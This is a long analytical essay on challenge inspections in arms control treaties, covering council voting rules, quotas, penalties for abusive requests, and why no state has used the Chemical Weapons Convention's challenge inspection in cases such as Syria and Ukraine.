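The choice between a red and a green light matters much less when abstentions don't count and the threshold is a simple majority. The two rules then give different results only if the vote is tied or the council doesn't vote. Otherwise, the side with more votes wins under either rule. With 20 members for, 20 against and 11 abstaining, inspectors could investigate an alleged attack on another state's territory but not a suspect laboratory.

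Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*, written for the Arms Control Association's journal, gives the same fractions but describes them as majorities of the council. If that meant all 51 members, the gap would be much wider. With the same 11 abstentions, opponents would need six more votes to stop the field investigation, and supporters would need six more to approve the facility investigation.

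### Why the rules differed

In *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, Rissanen (2001) reported from the talks that many Western delegations wanted a red-light filter for both field and facility investigations, while many non-aligned states wanted a green-light vote. Tóth's compromise gave each side its preferred rule for some investigations, depending on their subject and place. Australia's 1996 draft of the test ban treaty had also combined the two rules, but which one applied depended on the source of the evidence.

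He treated the alleged use of biological weapons on the requesting state's own territory as the most serious case, so investigations of it were the hardest to stop. A state also needs less protection from inspectors it has invited. It may be falsely accusing a neighbour, but it opens its own hospitals and farmland to inspection.

Outbreaks are more ambiguous, since most have natural causes. A government that could easily demand an investigation of any outbreak in a neighbouring country might do so to embarrass that country or damage its exports. Facility investigations carry the greatest risk to trade secrets and military research, which is probably why they needed a vote in favour.

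The draft also prevented states from using a field investigation, which was easier to get approved, to bypass the stricter voting rule for facility investigations. If a field investigation led to a suspicious laboratory, the inspectors could not enter it automatically. The requesting state, or someone else entitled to do so, would have to ask for a facility investigation, and the council would vote again under the stricter rule.

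Even if that vote had succeeded, the inspectors would have had limited powers. According to Brugger, the inspected state would have had up to 108 hours after notification to provide access, and a facility investigation could have lasted no more than 84 hours without the state's consent. The state would have made the final decision on access and could have refused to allow sampling.

A "clarification visit" was less accusatory than a facility investigation but could have been harder to obtain. The council could have imposed one if a state's declaration remained unclear after correspondence and a meeting. Rissanen writes that this would have required consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds majority, while a facility investigation would have needed only a simple majority. A government that could not get a clarification visit might therefore have accused the other state of a breach instead.

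The draft satisfied neither side. The European Union wanted a red-light filter for every investigation, and China complained about how the council would decide on them. Tóth said the draft was meant to make all delegations unhappy, as a sign of balance.

### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. His speech, reprinted in the State Department release *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (International Information Programs, 2001), mainly criticised declarations and regular visits. He said that thousands or even tens of thousands of American facilities could be relevant to the convention, but that a protocol could require declarations from only a small and almost random selection of them, and inspectors would visit only some of those. He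 added that most visits would take place in countries unlikely to have a weapons programme.

Mahley also thought the visits would endanger commercial secrets and biodefence work, of which the United States had more than any other participant. Competitors or hostile governments could make unfounded allegations that a company could refute only by revealing what it wanted to protect. A different voting rule for facility investigations would therefore have been very unlikely to win American support. On outbreaks, however, Mahley wanted investigators to have more freedom, and he criticised other delegations' attempts to restrict them.

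Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, replied that several of these concerns had no basis in the draft. They pointed out that delegations speaking for more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had just endorsed the draft as the basis for an agreement, though this is weaker than accepting its contents. In May, Rissanen had found delegations still far apart on export controls and on the conditions for entry into force, so the talks might have failed even with American support.

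The other states were mostly unwilling to continue without the United States. The talks ended in August without a protocol or even an agreed report, according to the Acronym Institute (2001), so nobody has used the five rules. Governments have since returned to the subject, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) includes compliance and verification among the measures under discussion.

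### Quotas instead of votes

Under a quota, a state must accept a fixed number of inspections in a given period, and no council judges the reasons for them. The best-known examples are two agreements on conventional forces in Europe.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited the tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons of NATO and Warsaw Pact members. After the initial reductions had been made and checked, its Protocol on Inspection required each state to accept a yearly number of inspections at declared sites equal to 15 per cent of its "objects of verification", mainly military units and storage sites. A state with 200 such objects had to accept 30 inspections. The quota for challenge inspections in undeclared areas was 23 per cent of that number, or about seven for the same state. The inspected state could refuse a challenge inspection, but it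 then had to give reasonable assurance that the area contained no weapons limited by the treaty.

The Vienna Document is a politically binding agreement among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe to exchange military information and allow visits. Under its 2011 version, a state need not accept more than three inspections of specified areas a year, or more than one from the same state. The requesting state chooses the area and sends its own inspectors, who may stay for 48 hours. The receiving state must agree unless its quota is used up or an emergency makes the visit impossible.

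The Vienna Document's quota limits harassment without requiring proof of a bad motive. A hostile neighbour can inspect only once a year, and a group of them only three times in total. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no such limit and leaves its council to stop repeated requests.

A quota also makes inspections easier to request. Unused inspections lapse at the end of the year, so governments have a reason to request them even when they suspect nothing. A request therefore doesn't amount to an accusation, and a government that does suspect a violation can request an inspection without revealing its suspicion. Members of the conventional forces treaty carried out several thousand inspections, mostly at declared sites, while no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 24 years.

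The drawback is that friends of the inspected state can use up the quota. Three allies could each inspect it in January, find nothing, and leave it free to refuse everyone else until the next year. A single ally can't do this alone because each state is limited to one inspection a year, but that limit also applies to the neighbour with the most to fear. Even without collusion, a state whose quota is used up by the end of March can refuse everyone for the next nine months, so a government that becomes suspicious in October has to wait until January.

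Allies could not so easily use up the quota in Tóth's draft protocol. The draft capped visits of all kinds at 120 a year worldwide, and between half and three quarters of them would go to declared facilities chosen at random. According to Pearson and colleagues' analysis of the draft, no state would receive more than seven random visits a year, and each state with declared facilities would receive at least two in five years. Random selection gives allies no influence over who gets inspected, but it doesn't help a government that suspects a particular laboratory. That government would have needed an investigation, and the draft put no yearly cap on investigations.

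A quota also cannot bind a state that leaves the agreement. Russia suspended its participation in the conventional forces treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, and the NATO members then suspended the treaty too.

### The Secretary-General's mechanism

The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons without a council's approval. The General Assembly established this mechanism in 1987, and the Security Council reaffirmed it in 1988. According to UNODA's *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, the Secretary-General can launch an investigation when any UN member reports an alleged use, and can send a team to the site. The reporting state need not be a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Biological Weapons Convention.

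The Secretary-General alone decides whether to act, since he or she is authorised but not required to do so. He or she can reject a flimsy report without assembling a majority, and a state's allies cannot vote to protect it. But a Secretary-General who depends on the great powers for political support may hesitate to accuse one of them. The mechanism also covers only alleged use, so a government that suspects a secret stockpile cannot invoke it.

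Investigators still need to get into the country. *Biological weapons* (2020), a post on the Arms Control Law blog, notes that members of the Biological Weapons Convention have undertaken at their review conferences to cooperate fully with such investigations. This undertaking is weaker than the duty to admit a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Missions under the mechanism went to Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992. In March 2013, Syria itself asked for an investigation after an alleged attack near Aleppo, and other governments reported further attacks. Talks about which sites the investigators could visit delayed their arrival until August. They were in Damascus when rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta, and they collected samples there within days.

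The Biological Weapons Convention has a separate procedure for complaints about any breach, which go to the Security Council. In October 2022 Russia requested an investigation of "military biological activities" in Ukraine. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, writes that council members found Russia's evidence unconvincing and voted against the proposal. Only Russia and China supported it, while Britain, France and the United States opposed it and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes and no veto, so the abstentions alone would have defeated it. Russia could also have vetoed any investigation of itself under the same procedure, however good the evidence.

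### Article 8 of the Mine Ban Convention

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997, which prohibits anti-personnel mines, has no executive council, so a meeting of all its members makes the decision. Under Article 8, a member first sends a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the other state has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the requesting state can take the matter to the next regular meeting or propose a special one. If at least a third of all members favour a special meeting within 14 days, the Secretary-General must convene it within another 14 days.

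The meeting tries to reach consensus on whether to take the matter further, but a majority of those present and voting is enough. If it needs more information, it authorises a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts, also by majority. The accused state receives at least 72 hours' notice, and the mission may stay for up to 14 days, with no more than seven days at any one site. The accused state can also invite a mission at any time, and no vote is then needed.

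In a convention with 160 members, 54 would have to support a special meeting, and 81 would have to attend for a quorum. If exactly 81 attended and all voted, 41 votes would be enough to send the mission. The final vote is therefore easier to win than one under the test ban treaty, which requires 30 votes out of 51, but convening the meeting is harder. At that stage, a member that does not respond has the same effect as one that opposes the request, as under a green-light vote.

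If the accused state uses its full 28 days and the other steps take as long as the article allows, the experts arrive after about two months. This would be far too slow for a nuclear test. The delay matters less for a minefield because mines stay in the ground for years, though a government could use the time to move a hidden stockpile.

No meeting had authorised a mission by the end of 2024. Members have preferred to discuss suspicions informally, and in 2014 they set up a committee on cooperative compliance to do so.

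### How common challenge inspections are

Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements gives a rough idea of how common these arrangements are. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) counts 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements, dating from 1959 to 2015. Thirteen of them, about one in eight, involve verification on challenge. The figures include every mechanism the agreements provide for, regardless of how often states use it.

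International bodies carry out nine of those 13, but only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. In the other four, the parties inspect each other. Chennery and colleagues infer that institutional credibility matters when relations are adversarial. This is plausible, because an accused government can more easily admit international staff than its accuser's officers. But the pattern may partly reflect the number of parties. In agreements between two parties, 58 of 61 mechanisms rely on the parties' own inspectors, presumably because there is seldom an organisation to send anyone else.

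*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) uses the same database to score verification strength from 0 to 100, partly by whether a state can delay or reject an inspection. The US-Soviet START I treaty on strategic nuclear weapons scores 58.69, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which never got its protocol, scores 18.82. The Open Skies Treaty, whose members must accept a quota of observation flights, scores 36.47. Wan and colleagues attribute this to its automatic triggers and depth of access, and recommend prioritising both. Their scoring favours these features because they chose the weights. Both analyses came out of a two-day research event.

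## Frivolous requests, spying and the penalties for abuse

Governments that want a strict filter on requests usually warn of "abuse", but the word covers three kinds of request. A groundless request has no serious suspicion behind it. A harassing request is meant to disrupt or embarrass the accused state, whatever the evidence. A spying request has good evidence of a breach behind it, but the government making it mainly wants to learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. A rule that stops one kind may not stop the others.

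### Who fears what

Israel mainly feared harassment and the exposure of its nuclear facility at Dimona. The requesting state proposes the inspection area, which can be as large as a square about 32 kilometres on each side, so a hostile neighbour could cite a doubtful tremor in the Negev desert and draw the boundaries to include Dimona, even though a reactor is an unlikely place for a test explosion. According to Johnson, Israel wanted a right to exclude facilities at the start of an inspection and to exempt sensitive ones on grounds of national security, proprietary rights, or health and safety. A state that used the exemption would still have had to show by other means that it had not conducted a nuclear explosion there. The final treaty provides only for managed access, which Israel accepted but was not fully satisfied with.

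China and Pakistan said false American intelligence had already harmed them, so they had more reason to fear groundless requests. A state can make such a request honestly if its intelligence service is mistaken. The accused state bears the burden of the inspection either way, and it usually cannot examine the source of the intelligence. China and Pakistan also worried about espionage.

Chemical companies risk losing trade secrets. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports on a workshop in Washington where 28 experts from eight countries worked through a fictional inspection. He writes that research laboratories and pilot plants, where companies test new processes on a small scale, are generally the most sensitive parts of a commercial site.

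The United States shared these fears. It was well placed to exploit inspections elsewhere, but it also had a great deal to hide. According to Johnson, one explanation for the American retreat from "anytime, anywhere" inspections is that the chemical industry and the defence and intelligence agencies became more involved once a convention looked achievable. Some of the officials who objected may have been responsible for nuclear weapons and feared the precedent.

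### What a vote can detect

A council has to judge a request from the request's contents, any further information the council receives and what its members know about the two governments. A groundless request is the easiest kind to recognise, for instance if the satellite picture shows the wrong building. The test ban council can also compare the accusation with data from the monitoring network.

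Thin evidence is not a reliable sign of bad faith, though. Tucker notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the requesting state keep its sources secret. Workshop participants thought governments were unlikely to disclose sensitive intelligence, because anything the council discusses will probably leak, and expected them to use press reports where they could. An honest government protecting a source may therefore submit much the same documents as one with no evidence.

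Harassment is hard to recognize from a single request but becomes clearer when requests are repeated. Timing may also help identify it, if a request arrives just before an election or an important trade negotiation.

A vote will hardly ever catch a request meant for spying, because the evidence in such a request is good by definition. Suppose that one in ten well-documented requests is an attempt to spy. If the evidence in those requests is as convincing as in the others, the council learns nothing about the motive by reading it and should still put the chance of spying at one in ten. Even if the council guessed the motive correctly, it would face a difficult choice, because the accused state might really be making nerve agent, and refusing the inspection would then protect the weapons as well as the secrets.

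A higher voting threshold does little to solve this problem. States with large intelligence services can document their requests best, and the United States, the main target of China's complaints, also has many allies who might vote for an inspection. A green-light vote is more likely to stop spying by a state with few allies.

| Kind of abuse | What might reveal it | Whether a vote can stop it | More suitable remedy |
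|---|---|---|---|
| Groundless request | False or contradictory evidence | Often, if the fault is obvious | A penalty for inventing evidence |
| Harassing request | Repetition and timing | Sometimes, after several requests | A quota, or suspending the right to request |
| Spying request | What the requesting state's observer tries to find out | Hardly ever | Limits on what inspectors see and report |

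### Limits on what inspectors see and report

Managed access lets the inspected state negotiate how much the team sees. Tucker explains that at a pilot plant, the state might ask the team to wait at the door while one inspector walks through to check for prohibited weapons or activities.

In the workshop's scenario, the inspected state offered access to five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If one room contained weapons work, the inspectors would have a one in three chance of entering it. If three rooms did, their chance of entering at least one would be

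1 − C(12,5)/C(15,5) = 1 − 792/3,003 ≈ 74 per cent,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k rooms from n. Some participants thought the method unsuitable for this laboratory, since it works best for buildings that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as storage bunkers. Several would have let the inspectors walk through the whole building with the doors open before choosing five rooms. This would have given them a better chance of finding a violation, but it would also have shown them more of the state's confidential work.

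Chemical analysis involves a similar compromise. As Tucker describes the practice in 2002, the OPCW required "blinding" software, which withholds part of the results to protect commercial secrets. At the strictest of its five levels, the inspectors learn only whether a sample contains a chemical from Schedule 1, the convention's list of warfare agents and their closest ingredients. They cannot tell which chemical it is or whether the machine is working properly. The software also ignores chemicals outside the convention's schedules, so the team would have to send a suspected new agent to an outside laboratory. Tucker suggests protecting secrets instead by analysing every sample in front of the inspected state's representatives, so that the chemists could see the full results.

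The test ban treaty requires inspectors to start with the least intrusive procedures wherever possible and to use more intrusive ones only as necessary. The US commentary in FAS attributes this rule to some states' fears that others would abuse inspections to gather information. The inspected state also sees the draft report and has 48 hours to identify unrelated information that it wants to keep inside the secretariat. The director-general must consider these objections and accept them where possible, but makes the final decision. This check matters because the finished report goes to every member. Chemical weapons inspectors put confidential information in a classified annex, which stays at OPCW headquarters.

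These limits work less well against the observer the requesting state may send. Inspectors have a duty of secrecy to the organisation, but the observer works for the requesting government and reports to it afterwards. According to Tucker, the observer does not have the same duty to protect sensitive data. During a British mock inspection, the person playing the observer had an intelligence mission and a list of things to find out. The hosts kept the observer in a small room throughout the inspection, and the observer called a press conference to accuse them of hiding essential information.

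The inspected state can refuse an observer under both treaties, but the inspection report must record the refusal. Under the test ban treaty, the state also needs reasonable grounds to refuse, according to the US commentary in FAS. Refusal can also deprive the inspectors of guidance, because an observer can tell them in confidence where to look. Tucker recommends giving observers enough access to confirm that the team has done a thorough job. This is probably the best compromise, though an observer can learn a good deal while checking the inspectors' work.

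### The penalties

After a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the council reviews the inspectors' final report. Under paragraph 22 of Article IX, it considers separately whether the accused state broke the convention, whether the request was within the convention's scope and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If the requesting state abused that right, paragraph 23 obliges the council to examine whether that state should bear "any of the financial implications" of the inspection, though the council may decide to charge it nothing. The council can also recommend further measures to the conference, but Article IX does not list suspension as a penalty for abuse.

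According to Tucker, a finding of abuse takes a two-thirds majority. That is 28 votes, three fewer than the council needs to stop an inspection beforehand. The requesting and inspected states may both take part in the review, and paragraph 24 does not repeat the rule that excludes them from the vote on stopping an inspection. A requesting state with a council seat could therefore presumably vote on its own penalty.

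A government appears to face no penalty under Article IX if the council stops its request within the first 12 hours, even though 31 members thought the request bad enough to stop. The review starts from the final report, and a stopped request leads to no inspection and so no report. Paragraph 17 also rules out further action on the request.

The test ban treaty has almost the opposite gap. Paragraph 67 of Article IV applies if the council refuses a request because it is frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason. The council must then decide whether to take measures, which may include:

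- making the requesting state pay for the secretariat's preparations;
- suspending its right to request inspections for a period;
- suspending its right to sit on the council for a period.

The council can impose these without asking the conference of all members, as the US commentary in FAS notes. Paragraph 67 does not cover an inspection that runs its full course. The council can still find afterwards that the requesting state abused its right, but it must then act under Article V, the treaty's general enforcement article. Johnson writes that the possible measures include suspending membership rights and, in particularly grave cases, going to the United Nations. Under Article V, however, the conference can suspend a state's rights only if the state has failed to correct a compliance problem by a deadline, and a state that used an inspection to spy can repay the cost but cannot return the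 information it gained.

| Stage | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council refuses the request | No penalty in Article IX | Payment for preparations, suspension of the right to request, suspension from the council |
| Council ends the inspection as frivolous or abusive | No such procedure in Article IX | The same measures |
| Inspectors finish their work | Possible payment of costs; recommendations to the conference | Measures under Article V |

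The specific penalties in paragraph 67 therefore suit groundless requests, which the council may recognise at once, and repeated harassment. They are unlikely to affect a competent spy, whose request will probably be approved and whose inspection will give the council no obvious reason to end it early.

Even a refused request does not automatically lead to a penalty, because the members who withheld their votes may only have doubted the evidence. The council would have to decide that the request was frivolous or abusive. Paragraph 67 sets no majority for this decision, so the ordinary rule for matters of substance, 34 votes out of 51, presumably applies. Eighteen members could then prevent a penalty, so a state that won between 18 and 29 votes for its request would not get its inspection but could still escape punishment if those supporters did not vote to penalize it.

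### Honest mistakes

Neither treaty explicitly protects a government that makes an honest mistake, but both treat abuse as a separate question from whether the accused state broke the treaty, so an inspection that finds nothing does not by itself prove abuse. Members of both treaties are supposed to avoid "unfounded" requests, but the penalties cover only "abuse" in the Chemical Weapons Convention and "frivolous or abusive" requests in the test ban treaty. A government could argue that its request was unfounded but sincere, and so not punishable.

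The argument is reasonable, but the council might reject it. Neither text requires proof of bad faith, and members may disagree about what counts as abuse. Tucker records that in January 2002 John Bolton, then a US under secretary of state, complained that some members portrayed the challenge procedure itself as amounting to an abuse of political power. Council members who held this view might want to punish an honest request.

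A penalty for every inspection that found nothing would mostly punish governments that made honest requests. Suppose a government puts the probability of a violation at 20 per cent, and inspectors find half of all violations. If a missed violation is nine times as harmful as a needless inspection, the inspection is worthwhile, because 20 per cent is just above the 18 per cent threshold worked out earlier. But it will confirm a violation only 10 per cent of the time.

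Suppose the government values a confirmed violation at 20 units and loses 1 unit by making the accusation. With a 10% chance that inspectors confirm a violation, the request is worth 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1 unit. If the council imposes a penalty of 2 units whenever inspectors find nothing, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 units. That lowers the value of the request to −0.8 units and deters an honest government from making it. A government that wants unrelated secrets worth 5 units gets them whether or not the inspectors find a violation. Even with the full penalty, it gains 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 units, so the penalty would not deter it from spying.

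Suspending the right to request inspections could be worse for an honest state than a fine. If the honest state suspected a neighbor of cheating, the neighbor would know that the honest state could not request another inspection until the suspension ended.

An inspection that finds nothing may not show that the accusation was wrong. Tucker's workshop expected a violator to keep inspectors out of any building that contained filled chemical munitions, because refusing to cooperate would do less political damage than being caught. A fair penalty would therefore depend on evidence of bad faith, such as forged documents or repeated requests about a site that inspectors had already cleared. That would still leave most spying unpunished, but it would not deter a government with a serious though uncertain suspicion from requesting an inspection.

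### How justified the fears are

There is no record of abuse to examine, because no challenge inspection took place in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 24 years and there is no test ban council that could approve one. The fear of spying rests mainly on an analogy with the UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s. According to press reports in 1999, American intelligence used those inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

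The best argument for taking the fear of spying seriously is that governments have strong reasons to exploit any access they get. The organisers of the British exercise evidently thought a spying observer was realistic enough to rehearse for. The possible penalties are also small compared with the value of a major military secret, and the council can rarely prove a motive. The lack of past cases offers only limited reassurance, because nobody has tested the safeguards in a real inspection.

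But a challenge inspection is a clumsy way to spy. The requesting state makes a formal accusation, attracts attention and risks a retaliatory request. It cannot choose the inspectors, and the inspected state may have excluded some nationalities in advance. Tucker explains that under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to provide access, and that the inspection then lasts no more than 84 hours unless that state agrees to an extension. The workshop expected the hosts to take any photographs and each side to keep a copy. A government could often learn more, and more discreetly, from satellites or agents. That may be why no government tried it in those 24 years, though managed access or the risk of retaliation could also have deterred them.

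Trial inspections at British government sites, which concentrated on protecting national security information, provide more direct evidence about managed access. The British official who presented the results to the workshop concluded that "no building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided". However, Tucker notes that trial inspections in Britain and elsewhere had used teams of only about ten people. The workshop's scenario assumed 30 inspectors for a large chemical complex, and a real requesting state might be much more determined to learn secrets than colleagues in an exercise.

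The fear of spying therefore seems overstated as an argument for a stricter vote under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It is a stronger argument under the test ban treaty, whose inspectors may search a much larger area for up to 130 days. But a powerful state with a well-documented request could probably win 30 votes, so protecting the accused state's secrets would depend mainly on how well it managed the inspectors' access once they arrived.

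## Why the right to a challenge inspection has gone unused

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection by May 2002, when Tucker's workshop met in Washington. In 2020 Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, was still urging the United States and its allies to make the first request. Nothing suggests that this had changed by November 2026. A request goes to all 41 governments on the council and could hardly stay secret. Yet Britain's speech to that month's conference of members, published as the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, covered the suspicions about Russia, Syria and Sudan at some length without mentioning one. This evidence is indirect, and an official count of requests would be better. In the same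 speech, Britain welcomed a 2027 budget that funds 241 routine inspections of the chemical industry.

Members have had serious suspicions in that time. In each of the main cases they chose another way to pursue them.

### Iran and Guantánamo Bay

The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention. According to Greengarden, it alleged in 2000 that Iran was still producing chemical weapons and held several thousand tonnes of agent. Iran denied this. The United States made its accusations publicly, including in CIA reports to Congress, but never requested a challenge inspection. Such reports may embarrass the accused government, but they don't give inspectors access to suspected sites, so the dispute remained unresolved.

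According to Tucker, Cuba accused the United States of breaching the convention at the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Article IX covers any place under another member's control, so Cuba could have requested an inspection of the base even though it is on Cuban soil. Both countries had seats on the council in 2002, so the request would have gone ahead if at least nine of the other members had declined to oppose it. Cuba made no request, and its charge remained unresolved, like the American charge against Iran.

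The American official John Bolton said in January 2002 that a challenge inspection might sometimes be the most appropriate way to resolve a concern. Some officials and analysts already worried that the right would lose credibility unless somebody used it soon.

### Syria and the attack on Douma

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes after the sarin attack on Ghouta. The Security Council required it to give inspectors "immediate and unfettered access" to any site. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and by mid-2014 the declared stockpile had left the country. The inspectors could confirm only that Syria had given up what it had declared, and in 2017 the American ambassador to the OPCW called the declaration grossly incomplete.

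Members relied on a series of special arrangements instead of requesting a challenge inspection. In 2014 the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission, which established whether someone had used a toxic chemical in a particular attack, but its mandate did not cover who was responsible. The Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the OPCW and the UN, could name those responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018 the conference created an attribution team, which took over that task. All three started their investigations from an attack, so they did not cover stocks of weapons that nobody had yet used.

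The convention's own procedure for investigating alleged use has a similar limit. Greengarden points out that it gives inspectors access to areas an attack may have affected, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, which will seldom include the place where the weapons came from. It also works best when the victim is a state that wants investigators to come, and a government that gasses its own population is unlikely to invite them.

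On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, near Damascus, and killed about 43 people. The fact-finding mission set out five days later, but a hostile crowd and the danger from explosives kept it out of the town for almost a week after it reached Syria. It eventually concluded that the attackers had used a chemical containing reactive chlorine. By then the United States, Britain and France had already fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites, 76 of them at the Barzah research centre.

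Greengarden argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. They evidently knew which buildings they suspected, since they had the coordinates for a missile strike. He also counts 12 council members that would probably have supported a request, which could have gone ahead as long as at least 11 did not oppose it.

Inspectors had visited Barzah twice in 2017, under the council's decision of November 2016. On 19 January the secretariat gave notice of a first visit on the 29th, but Syria postponed it on security grounds, and the team did not arrive until 25 February. The team did not see the whole site, although the council had demanded access to every room. Neither inspection found any chemical on the convention's schedules or any activity that broke the convention.

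A challenge inspection would have been much quicker, since Syria would have had to provide access within 108 hours of the team's landing. The United States could also have sent an observer. Greengarden emphasizes the checks at the site's exits, but he is probably too optimistic that they would have stopped Syria from removing weapons undetected. The inspected state keeps watch until the inspectors reach the site, and according to Tucker the OPCW considered this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility". Even after the team takes over, it is not allowed to search private cars.

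### What inspectors found after Assad

What inspectors have found since President Assad's government fell in December 2024 gives some idea of how much the earlier routes had missed.

Syria had declared 26 locations. The OPCW now has reason to suspect more than 100 others, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). If all these suspicions are correct, Syria declared roughly one location in five. Inspectors had visited over 20 sites by June 2026, many of which Assad had kept closed to them, according to Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026). They found aerial bombs of the type dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and rockets of the type that hit Ghouta in 2013. The OPCW had therefore investigated these attacks for years while weapons of the same types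 lay in places Syria had not told it about.

In August 2026 the inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. The OPCW's director-general said this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to the Syrian state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). In early November a team identified what it believed to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons, so the search is not over.

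It doesn't follow that a challenge inspection in 2018 would have found the bombs. The new government had by June facilitated 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to UN News' *Syria*. A requesting state would have had no such help, and each request would have covered a single site for 84 hours. If five of 100 suspected sites held munitions and a group of states picked five at random, its chance of finding at least one would have been

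1 − C(95,5)/C(100,5) ≈ 23 per cent.

Good intelligence would have improved the odds of finding the weapons, though Syria's efforts to move them would have made this harder. The munitions also may not yet have been at these sites in 2018.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

Ukraine says that Russian forces have used munitions containing tear gas and other toxic chemicals more than 14,000 times since 2022, and that soldiers needed medical care after some 3,000 incidents. The convention bans tear gas in warfare but not in policing. Russia denies Ukraine's claims and accuses Ukraine of using banned chemicals itself.

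Ukraine asked the OPCW for technical assistance, and in 2024 the secretariat confirmed that samples from several places contained CS, a common tear gas. Quell (2026) notes in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* that the secretariat does not usually investigate who used a chemical. Ukraine therefore carried out its own investigation with the secretariat's help. It focused on one attack, on 20 September 2024, in which a drone dropped a grenade into a trench near the village of Illinka. Two OPCW-approved laboratories found CS in the samples.

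The Ukrainian investigators also traced the grenade. In their account, summarised in UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*, a Russian state arms company mass-produces such grenades and delivers them to a military arsenal, which supplies units at the front. Russia's envoy replied that the 79-page report rests on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*).

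The dispute is well suited to a request for inspectors at the factory or the arsenal, because Ukraine cannot examine either from its own side of the front. However, in a joint statement on 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union instead asked for the OPCW's mechanisms to identify the perpetrators, as quoted in Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot*. Britain likewise called independent identification "the necessary next step". The United States and Britain have also imposed sanctions on Russian officials and organisations over the use of chemical weapons, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*.

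There is a fairly good reason for this choice. Inspectors who found tear gas grenades at a Russian factory would have proved little, since Russia could say they were for the police. The inspectors would need delivery records linking the grenades to front-line units, and Russia would have several days to alter or remove them. An attribution team can work from samples, videos and captured munitions without entering Russia, though it cannot see what is still in the arsenal.

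### Six explanations

Governments rarely explain why they have not done something, so any explanation of why none has requested a challenge inspection is partly guesswork. The possible explanations can still be compared with the cases.

Fear of exposing its intelligence sources may deter a state from requesting an inspection. Greengarden cites an earlier article by Tucker that offers this as a possible reason for American restraint over Iran, which is plausible because little of the evidence was public. This explanation does not fit Syria in 2018, when the United States revealed which sites it suspected by bombing them. Greengarden adds that social media had thousands of videos of chemical attacks. These would have helped to justify a request, but a video of gas in a cellar does not show where the cylinder was stored, so the requesting state would still have needed some intelligence to choose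 a site. Concern for secrecy can hardly have deterred Ukraine, which sent its evidence about the factory and the arsenal to all 193 members.

The damage that finding nothing would do better explains why the right has gone unused. The experts at the 2002 workshop thought inspectors were unlikely to find filled munitions and more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies. The secretariat estimated that a team could collect and analyse only about five to seven samples on site. In Syria, American officials believed that some of the remaining chemicals were in schools and apartment buildings. If they were right, a challenge inspection of a known research centre would have missed those chemicals.

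Barzah shows how a clean inspection result can help the accused state. After the air strikes, scientists at the centre told reporters that they had been making medicines, and the two inspections of 2017 supported their account. Even Greengarden, who wanted a tougher policy towards Syria, found it unclear why the coalition had attacked a site that inspectors had twice cleared. He argues that a state can request another inspection after a clean result, but repeated requests about the same site would begin to look like harassment.

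Any government with secrets of its own worries about retaliation, which Tucker lists among the factors likely to influence when a state makes a request. The United States has a large chemical industry and many military laboratories, and Cuba had already named a possible target. Greengarden suggests that several states make a request jointly so that no single one bears the blame. He also expects the council to stop a retaliatory request as frivolous or abusive. But he thinks the council is highly unlikely to reach the majority needed to stop an American request, and even the condemnation of Syria in July 2020 did not win that many votes. A Syrian request about an American laboratory would therefore probably have gone ahead, and a joint request might only have given Syria more countries to retaliate against.

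Protection by a powerful ally only partly explains why the right has gone unused. Russia and China vetoed sanctions against Syria in the Security Council, but neither has a veto in the OPCW's council. Russia could still limit the consequences of an inspection by disputing the findings and blocking any UN penalty, which may have made a request seem hardly worth the trouble. But the Western powers bombed Syria and imposed sanctions without the Security Council's approval, so evidence from an inspection would still have been useful to them.

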